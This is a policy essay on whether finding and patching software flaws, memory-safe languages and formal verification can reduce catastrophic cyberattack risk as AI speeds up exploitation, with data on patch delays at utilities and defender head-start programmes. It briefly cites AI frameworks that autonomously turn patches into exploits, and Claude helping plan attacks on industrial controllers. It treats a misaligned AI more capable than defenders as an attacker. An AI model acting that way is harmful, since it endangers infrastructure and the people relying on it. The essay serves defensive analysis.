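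Hardening could prevent at most the share of otherwise successful attacks that need a break-in and have no substitute for it, which is f × (1 − s) in the earlier model. Researchers could estimate this share directly, without estimating f and s separately, by asking teams of experts with AI assistance to pursue harmful goals in a simulation, first with every route open and then with break-ins ruled out. If 60 of 100 teams succeeded the first time and 45 of 100 comparable teams succeeded the second time, perfect hardening would prevent a quarter of the successes, and real hardening would prevent fewer.

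The researchers would have to repeat the exercise for different levels of harm. Ruling out break-ins might prevent nearly all remote attacks that black out a region but only a few of the plans for lasting control of humanity, and an average of the two results would hide the one that matters most to people worried about extinction. Judges would also have to decide whether each plan had succeeded, which is fairly easy for an attack on a simulated power grid and very hard for a political takeover. The results would be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because the exercise relies on expert teams, who are a reasonable stand-in only for human attackers such as terrorists with AI.

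Records of what AI agents do in ordinary work would help with weaker systems. Companies could sort harmful or unauthorised actions by whether the agent exploited a flaw, stole a password or used access someone had given it. Drills in which several utilities fail at once could show how much faster attackers would have to become to outpace repairs.

Any estimate would need regular updating, because the share depends on how people use AI. As more banks and power companies give AI agents logins and broad permission to act, harmful agents have less need to break in.

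## Whether finding and fixing flaws leaves attackers with fewer

An attacker rarely needs one particular flaw to break in. If defenders fix one, another may work just as well. Finding and fixing flaws therefore keeps attackers out only if attackers eventually struggle to find any, or if defenders happen to fix the ones attackers would have used.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its maker finds and fixes 80 of them. An attacker who knew one of the original 100 has an 80% chance of losing it, and an attacker who knew five has a 32% chance of losing all five. If the program had 10,000 flaws instead, fixing 80 would take the maker the same work, but the attacker with one flaw would have only a 0.8% chance of losing it, and the attacker with five would almost certainly still get in.

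The total matters less if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose today's attackers can find only 100 of the 10,000 flaws, and all 80 fixes are among those 100. The maker has then removed 80% of the flaws these attackers could find, even though 9,920 remain. But this protection lasts only until attackers get a better tool that can find the other 9,900.

### Early attempts to see flaws running out

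In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer of them in software. If the flaws in a release were running out, people should find fewer as it aged. Rescorla used a public database to check four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, each with more than 100 known flaws. None showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. When he grouped flaws by the year they had entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline.

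When Rescorla pooled all the data, the supply of flaws appeared to decline, with a half-life he gives as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. But this was a best case, because many of the programs were too new to contain old flaws, which made old flaws look scarcer than they were. He could not rule out the possibility of no decline.

If it isn't shrinking, publishing a fix may do more harm than good, because it tells attackers about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. In Rescorla's model, publishing reduces the expected damage only if

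p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. C_public is the damage from attacks after the announcement, and C_private is the extra damage an attacker could do in secret beforehand. If C_public and C_private are equal, p must be above 50% for finding and announcing the flaw to reduce expected damage. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must be above 80%. If attackers had thousands of flaws to choose from, p for any one of them would be tiny.

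Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks, which are also forms of hardening.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered him with better data on one system. They searched the old code of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, to find when each flaw had entered. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

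The evidence of a decline was statistically strong, but the decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. Using their best-fitting model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end of the study, which implies that roughly 40 remained. OpenBSD was also close to a best case, since few projects look for flaws so carefully. In an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment estimated a faster decline from less data.

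*Software Security Economics*, a later study of three other software systems, found no evidence that the rate of fixes fell as diminishing returns would predict. It also found that most fixes worked the first time.

Ozment and Schechter acknowledge a weakness that all of these studies share, which is that nobody knows how hard people were looking for flaws. A steady rate of reports could mean that flaws are plentiful, or that more and more people are searching for a dwindling number. The rate could fall because flaws are running out, or because people have lost interest in an old program.

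### Finding the same flaw twice

Another way to study the question is to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained rare access to records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years from its initial discovery until the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

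In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, so an attacker who began the year with 100 secret flaws would lose about six. Replacements were also quick to build. Once the researchers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the small overlap. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be so hard to find that few people find any. If flaws are numerous, an attacker will soon replace one that defenders fix, but if they are hard to find, each fix deprives the attacker of something valuable.

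The overlap also varies with the period measured, from under 1% over 90 days to 40% over the full 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. It could not measure how often a rival spy agency found the same flaw and kept it secret.

The case of Heartbleed suggests that searchers don't choose flaws at random. This flaw in OpenSSL, software that millions of websites use to encrypt traffic, went unnoticed for a little over two years. Then, according to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found it within a few days of each other. If attackers and defenders also tend to have the same ideas at the same time, a fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker was about to use. Looking for flaws would then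 be more useful than the example of 10,000 equally findable flaws suggests.

### When more searching helps the defender

AI makes searching for flaws easier for both attackers and defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of attacks that use zero-days, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

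They explain why with the example of a country building a wall along its border. Walling half the border achieves little, because an invader can go round. The second half costs about the same but achieves far more. Similarly, an attacker who searches harder can at first exploit gaps in what the defender has checked, but eventually the defender has checked nearly everything and few gaps remain.

A simplified version, which is not their exact model, shows how this works for software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. For any single flaw the chance of this is p(1 − p), so the attacker's overall chance of success is

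1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance with 100 flaws | Attacker's chance with 10,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 10% |

With 100 flaws, AI that raised the share each side finds from 0.1% to 50% would badly hurt the defender, while AI that raised it from 50% to 99.9% would greatly help. With 10,000 flaws, a defender who finds 99.9% still leaves about ten, and an equally thorough attacker is nearly certain to find at least one.

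The table assumes that the two sides search independently, which may be too pessimistic. If both use the same AI model and the defender uses it first, the attacker may find only flaws that the defender has already fixed. Buterin hopes for this when he imagines everyone having a perfect flaw-finder. The defender then has to find every flaw that the attacker's model could find, rather than 99.999% of all flaws. That hope is more reasonable against a criminal using a public model than against a misaligned AI that is more capable than the defenders' own.

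Defenders must also do the searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag in technology, points out that the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is of little practical use to companies that don't invest in defence, because the attacker gains if only the attacker invests.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers generally have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI might affect each one. Several of the arguments concern the supply of flaws. The best-known argument for the attacker is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The reply is that many attacks must get past several defences in a row, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attacker.

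When one defender discovers a flaw, it can share the fix with everyone, but an attacker who shares a secret exploit risks losing it. Defenders can also scan their own private software with the best AI they can afford, while an intruder who tried to scan a gigabyte of it, or copy it out to scan elsewhere, might set off an alarm. Lohn notes that this last advantage disappears for open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers for as long as they like.

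Security experts commonly believe that the best attackers can get into any target if they have enough time. Lohn points out that this is true only if there are new flaws or techniques left to discover. If defenders with AI fix most flaws and design safer systems, even superhuman attackers might find no way in. But AI could also help people write more software, which would give attackers more code to search for flaws.

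Lohn concludes that the subject has too many parts for a single answer about whether attackers or defenders win. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) similarly argues that neither side's advantage is predetermined, and that decisions about how to develop and deploy AI can change it. Both seem right, but neither establishes how many flaws there are, which is the factor that matters most in the table.

### What AI has found

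AI systems have begun to find flaws in large numbers, though the published totals measure different things. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) lists several results from summer 2025. The company XBOW used AI to submit more than 1,000 new flaws in a few months and took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a service that pays people for reporting flaws. Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of flaws in open-source projects.

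In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems together found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. The organisers had planted these flaws to score the teams. The result is good evidence that AI can search for flaws quickly, but fixing planted flaws doesn't leave real attackers with fewer to exploit.

According to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026), the startup Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find a series of flaws in Java, a programming language that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a patch in November 2026, and CISA urged companies to update every system that runs Java. In October, researchers using models from OpenAI and Google had found two flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. Both flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Some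 companies and government agencies took their websites offline as a precaution.

Fixing these flaws clearly removed some good opportunities for attackers, but the age of the PHP flaws also shows how much a decade of human checking can miss. A better tool can be expected to turn up a burst of flaws when it is first run on old code, whether the code has 100 flaws left or 10,000. Running the same tool on the code again gives a better indication of how many remain.

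The discoveries weaken Rescorla's argument against publishing fixes. If an attacker can run a similar model on the same code, p in his inequality may be close to 1 rather than 0. Someone will then probably find the flaw anyway, so it is better for a defender to find it first.

Flaws in widely shared software also add more to the risk of catastrophe than other flaws do. Suppose an attacker must break into five separate systems to cause a disaster and has a 90% chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into all five is 59%, and it falls to 8% if fixing flaws cuts the chance for each system to 60%. But if all five run Java, one Java flaw might open all of them. Removing flaws from the most widely shared programs is therefore probably more valuable than removing the same number from programs that few people use.

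### New code brings new flaws

In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 flaws first appeared in versions released after the study began. Whether attackers end up with fewer flaws to exploit depends on both how fast developers introduce new ones and how fast defenders remove old ones.

Suppose a company finds and fixes 40% of its existing flaws each year, then adds 200 more in new code. The total settles at 500, where the company fixes as many flaws each year as it adds. If AI lets it find and fix 80% a year, the total settles at 250. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code and the number of new flaws, the total returns to 500 and the company is no safer than before.

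Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove some related results about the defences of AI systems, where an attack may simply be a cleverly worded request. They assume that defenders have at least a fixed chance, ε, of discovering each remaining attack in every round of testing. They also assume that every repair works and that later changes don't undo it. If there are N possible attacks, the chance that any of them still works after t rounds is then at most

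N(1 − ε)^t

With 100 attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, about 760 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of stopping them all. With 10,000 attacks, about 1,220 rounds are enough, but this assumes that the chance of discovering each attack stays at 1%, which probably means testing far more in each round. If defenders spread the original effort over 10,000 attacks, the chance for each falls to 0.01%, and the sufficient number of rounds rises to about 122,000.

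Majumdar and Chavan show that if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, defenders can eventually stop any particular attack and yet never have stopped them all. The same reasoning applies to software that keeps getting bigger, which is one reason to look for ways to prevent many flaws at once.

### Making common mistakes impossible

Heartbleed is an example of a mistake that a programming language can prevent. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message and ask for it back, to test that the connection still worked. The request also stated how long the message was, and the server didn't check this. If someone sent a few letters but claimed to have sent thousands, the server returned the letters along with whatever lay next to them in its memory, which could include passwords or secret keys.

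OpenSSL is written in C, a language that lets a program read past the end of a piece of data. In a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, a program that could do this normally either fails to compile or stops when it tries to read too far. A programmer could still forget to check the length, but the server would then refuse the request or crash instead of revealing its secrets. This protects against undiscovered flaws of this kind, however many there are.

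The main drawback of memory-safe languages is that people have to rewrite old programs, or at least their most exposed parts. Ordinary updates would take a long time to replace the old code. In a study of OpenBSD, 61% of the lines in the last version examined had not changed in seven and a half years. Even if its developers had written every new line in a memory-safe language from the start of the study, most of the system would still have been in the old language at the end.

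Rewriting code is also risky, because the new version may lack small fixes that programmers made to the old one over many years. And a memory-safe language doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page accepting an expired password. Java is memory-safe, but Calif still found flaws in it. A sensible place to start is small pieces of code that handle messages from untrusted senders, such as the part of OpenSSL that contained Heartbleed.

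### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a separate program checks every step. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was reliable.

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing usually cannot. A small function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years.

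The weak point of a proof is the specification, the rule that the code is proved to follow. Suppose the rule for the OpenSSL server had been "return as many characters as the request says the message contains". The server with Heartbleed obeyed that rule, so a proof would have confirmed that it was correct. The right rule was to return only what the other computer had actually sent. A person had to think of that rule, because proof-checking software can't check whether a rule is the one people need.

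Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the code. Lohn says that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software with a valid security proof, but that such proofs assume things such as reliable hardware. An attacker could attack the hardware instead. The proof still helps the defender, who has fewer things to protect.

Few programs have proofs because writing them has traditionally required scarce specialists and a great deal of time. Jack Inabinet's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* summarises Buterin's May 2026 essay, in which he argues that AI could change this. Buterin expects AI to speed up both the discovery of flaws and the writing of proofs, so that developers can remove flaws before anyone exploits them. His examples include Arklib, a project to build a fully verified version of a cryptographic tool called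 a STARK, and verified versions of the program that processes Ethereum's transactions.

He accepts that proofs can leave out important assumptions and that attackers may use flaws in hardware or neighbouring systems. His examples are programs whose jobs are fairly easy to define mathematically and whose failure could cost their users a lot of money. A water utility's control system is harder to specify, because its safe behaviour depends on pipes, pumps and people.

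Trying to write a proof can also reveal flaws that other methods miss. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading AI models often overlooked mistakes in the company's software for running blockchain transactions when asked to review the code in the ordinary way, but found them when asked for a proof. This makes sense, because an attempt to prove that incorrect code is correct has to fail somewhere, even if it's at a step a reviewer might skip because it looks fine. The paper covers one company's experience with its own software, so it doesn't show how often the method would work elsewhere.

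### How to tell whether flaws are running out

The number of flaws found each year depends on how hard people look, so a better test would keep the effort fixed. Researchers could take one release of a widely used program, fix every flaw an AI model finds, and repeat the process with the same amount of computing each time. If the first run found 100 flaws and the fifth found two, few flaws that model could find would remain. If a stronger model then immediately found another 100, the earlier decline would have shown only the limits of the weaker model.

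The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are in total. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40%. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain. If only two flaws appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000, with more than 900 still to find.

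Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It underestimates the total when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. Two teams using similar AI models would have the same problem. The researchers could reduce it by comparing people with AI, or models from different companies. They could also plant flaws, as DARPA did, and see what share each team missed, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

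Ozment and Schechter suggested that the cost of finding a new flaw might be a more useful measure of security than the rate of reports, particularly since a black market in secret flaws had emerged. A rising price for exploits against the same program would be a good sign if demand hadn't risen too.

Some governments' spending gives a rough idea of what attackers pay now. RAND's *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or about $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how long the underlying flaws would last. If defenders were exhausting the supply of flaws, this cost should rise, because old weapons would stop working sooner and new ones would be harder to build. But it could fall even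 while defenders fixed more flaws, if AI made replacement weapons cheap enough.

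## Whether fixes reach critical systems in time

Even if defenders find a flaw first, a computer stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch. That may happen overnight on a phone but take years on a pump controller. The value of finding flaws therefore depends on whether operators install patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

### Five days in October

In October 2026, two flaws that AI helped find in the programming language PHP went through every stage in public view. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, so that it can write and test a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

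In this case, attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Someone else may have found the flaws independently, or word may have leaked. News reports then appeared the night before the patch was released, and more attackers tried to exploit the flaws.

A filter from the security company CrowdSec blocked an attack at 10:37 UTC on 21 October. The public record of the PHP flaws appeared at 13:34, and the patch followed at 14:00 (CrowdSec, *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, told website owners to install the patch immediately or take their sites down until they could (Forlini, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, 2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks had identified 22.6 million installations that might be affected.

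Many owners had no patch to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for PHP 8.2 and later, but versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. To get the fix, their owners must upgrade to a newer version, which can break a website written for the old one. Sanabria, a security practitioner, pointed out that PHP also runs inside old home routers and office appliances, whose owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix. Sanabria considered these devices low-risk as long as strangers could not reach them over a network.

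The PHP2Shell attacks mostly failed. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but as of 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). One startup owner, however, reported a serious theft. After five days CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation, because no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP setup. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account.

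Sanabria attributed this largely to luck. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and the two security companies that apparently had working exploits kept them private. The episode is therefore weak evidence that defenders can beat attackers by patching quickly. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have done enormous damage in the same five days.

### Why a patch shows attackers where the flaw was

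A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because the lines it changes are usually where the mistake was. The patch for Heartbleed, for example, made servers check whether a message was as long as its sender claimed. Anyone comparing the old and new versions could see the added check and work out that unpatched servers lacked it. Software makers can withhold a written explanation of the flaw, but they can't hide the patch from attackers while giving it to millions of customers.

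Turning that clue into a working exploit used to require a specialist and often took weeks. Google announced in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (November 2026) that attackers were moving to autonomous methods. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's researchers had found an AI framework, software that directs AI agents through a series of tasks, that turned patches into exploits without human help. Attackers had used the framework in real attacks, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

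One such framework doesn't show how often the method works. But software can try every patch on the day it comes out, while a human specialist has to choose which ones to study. An obscure program used by a few hundred power stations might once have escaped attention for months after its maker released a patch, but those stations can no longer count on that delay.

Google had already seen signs of the change in data for January to August 2026. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose from about 11 to about 18. Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. It thought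 attackers might find it easier to have AI compare versions of a program than to look for unknown flaws.

An AI agent run by a security firm found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. A customer who took a week to patch would have been exposed to all six.

CISA counted more than 67,000 newly published flaws by late September, so attackers had used only about one in 500. A utility could safely delay most patches for a while if it knew which flaws attackers would use. Automation could make delay riskier by making exploits easier to produce and so raising the share of flaws that attackers use.

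### Days to exploit, weeks to install

The telecoms company Verizon publishes some of the best data on how quickly organisations patch. Its 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organisations and looks at flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

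The 43-day median presumably counts only flaws that were fully fixed, because only 26% had been, and a median for all flaws can't be calculated until at least half are fixed. If so, the true delay is longer than 43 days.

The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, organisations seem to have fixed about as many of these flaws as before and added the whole increase to their backlog. This calculation is only suggestive, because it combines a median with an overall share. But it fits *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which describes defenders who are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, gave Verizon more than a billion repair records.

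Attackers have meanwhile become much faster at exploiting flaws. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) compiles estimates from Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant of how long after a patch's release attackers first exploit a flaw. A negative number means the attack came before the patch. The last column below shows what would happen to an organisation that always took 43 days to install patches.

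| Year | Median time from patch to exploit | Position of an organisation that patches in 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | Safe with 20 days to spare |
| 2020 | 44 days | Safe with 1 day to spare |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | Exposed for 11 days |
| 2023 | 5 days | Exposed for 38 days |
| 2024 | −1 day | Exposed for 44 days |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | Exposed for 50 days |

These medians cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, so the typical flaw is much less dangerous. Faster patching still helps even when the first attack comes before the patch. Installing a patch within a week instead of 43 days would cut the exposure in the bottom row from 50 days to 14. In the PHP case, the earliest attempts came before the patch, but most came after it, when owners who patched quickly were already safe.

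xm4ch1ne projects a further fall to −10 days for 2026. That looks doubtful, since Google's figures suggest that this year's growth came mainly from attacks on flaws that were already public. More attacks of that kind would push the median up. They would also be easier to prevent, because a patch for the flaw usually exists.

Delays also build up before a fix exists. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they could not handle the load, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. AI may not shorten these delays soon. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, thinks AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

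### Why water and power companies lag

In late July 2026, hackers linked to Iran attacked water utilities in at least 12 US states. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), such utilities are among the country's easiest targets because of their overworked staff, small budgets, old operational technology and little tolerance for downtime.

Downtime is the hardest of these to fix with money. Restarting a controller can stop a pump that a town needs, so operators often save patches for a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year and patches appear at random times, the average wait is six months, about four times Verizon's median.

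Old equipment makes the delay worse because a controller can stay in use after its maker stops writing patches for it. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial security at Siemens Energy, predicts that AI will add to this problem, with many companies devoting their limited programming time to current products and dropping support for older ones. AI might then find hundreds of flaws in a twenty-year-old controller, and its maker might patch none of them. Siemens Energy sells equipment and security services to infrastructure operators, but the prediction seems reasonable.

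Even when a patch exists, someone must check that it works with the plant's other software. A large power company can keep a spare set of equipment for these tests, but a small water utility may depend on one employee or outside contractor who also has to maintain other systems, such as billing.

The victims in July would probably have gained more from taking their controllers off the internet than from patching faster. Jonathon Ellison of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told a conference the following week that the immediate challenge was coping with a faster pace while old weaknesses remained, "not runaway AI". The persistence of old weaknesses is a good argument for basic security work, but it also suggests that utilities may be slow to respond to warnings about AI.

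Few hackers understand industrial equipment, which helps protect utilities, but AI may remove that protection too. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a September report that found Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries. The intruder in Monterrey, who knew little about operational technology, had received similar help in January. The tests suggest that a lack of expertise will stop fewer attackers than it used to, but they don't show what would happen at a working plant, where staff might notice strange readings and take over by hand.

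### Targets that were not worth attacking

Many other organisations have relied on attackers choosing to spend their effort elsewhere. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls them "trailing-edge organisations". They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% required a second proof of identity at login, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

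Neglecting security can look sensible while attacks need skilled human labour. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small company, for an average gain of $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's time, it isn't worth doing, even if the company's defences are weak. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same attack becomes very profitable, even though the company's defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone argue that the supply of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that far more companies are vulnerable than hackers have had time to attack.

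They also think copying today's best defenders won't be enough. If AI produces exploits sooner, a company that finally reaches a two-week patching schedule may by then need a two-day one. They expect many companies to raise security spending only after serious damage, as companies usually have in the past.

The survey is an imperfect guide to critical infrastructure because it covers businesses of every kind, and a company can patch promptly without having a written policy. The economic argument applies best to criminals who want money. A water utility's limited funds would not deter a terrorist or an AI that wanted to cause chaos.

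### The cost of haste

Patches sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect, so installing every patch immediately is risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

A run of failures in November 2026 drew more attention to this worry. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on the 16th, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on the 17th. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report for the Associated Press that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

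Not all of these outages should be counted as consequences of AI finding flaws, because officials blamed security patching for only one of them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched the PHP flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports the same account from several other people. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

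The NSA publicly urged organisations to update PHP on 21 October. Its own network failed almost four weeks later and stayed disrupted for three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Matishak's sources said that the agency could still support the president's trip to Asia, and that its facility in Georgia continued its intelligence work on the Middle East. A utility with one technician has good reason to be careful about patching if an agency with so many experts can have this much trouble with a patch.

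The PHP patch had also caused smaller interruptions in October. The Associated Press's *Rush to Patch AI-Discovered Software Vulnerability that Could Impact 70% of Websites* (2026) describes outages and limited service at government sites while staff worked overnight. Some of these interruptions were deliberate, since an offline site can't be attacked.

How long to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose ten days of testing would cut the chance that a patch breaks a company's system from 2% to 0.5%. If a breakdown costs $1 million, testing saves $15,000 on average. If a break-in costs $10 million, the expected loss from waiting ten days exceeds those savings once the daily chance of a break-in is above 0.015%. At a water utility, a bad patch might do as much damage as an attacker. If either would cost $10 million, testing is worth the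 wait until the daily chance of a break-in reaches 0.15%, ten times the company's threshold.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a slow utility isn't necessarily careless. As AI speeds up the arrival of exploits, the daily chance of an attack rises, and a delay that used to be prudent becomes too risky. AI could also speed up testing, which would help utilities more than urging them to patch faster.

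### Giving defenders a head start

If attackers and defenders get a new flaw-finding model on the same day, the attackers may well benefit first, because an exploit is ready to use as soon as it works, while a patch still has to reach everyone. AI developers can try to offset this by giving the model to defenders early. This creates what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

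*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes two ways that AI developers have given defenders access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, to find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI chose a wider programme with several levels of access, which let qualified defenders use its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. OpenAI's approach reaches more of the people who need help than Anthropic's, but it is also more likely to let a model reach the wrong people.

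Both head starts were short. OpenAI had expanded its own programme by early June, so Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with a powerful model for this work. Ee and Kraprayoon say that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to trail the best models by about eight months. Counting from April, that would give attackers a model comparable to Mythos around December 2026. They could get one sooner if another country built its own, or if somebody copied a restricted model by training a new one on its answers.

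An eight-month head start gives defenders about 240 days. If they need 60 days to find a flaw and another 60 to write and test the patch, 120 days remain to install it. An organisation that patches in 43 days would finish well within that time. But a power station that installs patches only during a yearly shutdown has about a one-in-three chance of shutting down within those 120 days.

Ee and Kraprayoon worry that defenders will waste the time they are given. They compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the disease out for about two years. China's vaccines were less potent than the best Western ones and many elderly people had not been vaccinated, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. The equivalent would be keeping powerful models away from attackers for most of a year while hospitals and utilities did nothing to improve their security.

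One proposal is to help the most important organisations first. These could be companies that protect many customers at once, such as cloud providers, or those in sectors where failure would do the most harm, such as energy and water. Defenders would then need tools that fit their work, tested on simulated copies of industrial systems rather than on running plants. Many would also need visiting engineers to install the tools. The US health research agency ARPA-H is doing something similar for hospitals, spending more than $40 million to build tools that find and patch flaws automatically.

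Restricted access also means that useful models reach the public later, outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about what its model can do, and organisations outside the chosen group fall further behind. The PHP flaws stayed hidden until six months after Project Glasswing began, so the first head start had not removed all serious flaws from the most widely shared software.

A buffer can help against criminals and terrorists who are waiting for an open-weight model, but not against a misaligned AI that is itself the newest model.

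### A safe long run can follow a dangerous transition

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, accepts that something like Buterin's "endgame" could happen, with AI checking every line of code and patching flaws before attackers can use them. But Lahav argues that this is a poor guide to the next few years, when AI is increasing attackers' capabilities faster than defenders' capacity. In Lahav's view, people who plan for the transition as though it will resemble the end state will overlook this more urgent danger.

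As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 3% during a five-year transition and 0.1% afterwards. The total risk is then about 14% over the transition and about 3% over the following 30 years. Even a correct assessment of the long run would miss most of the risk if it ignored the transition. Shortening the transition to three years would cut its risk to about 9%, a larger reduction than making the end state perfectly safe would achieve.

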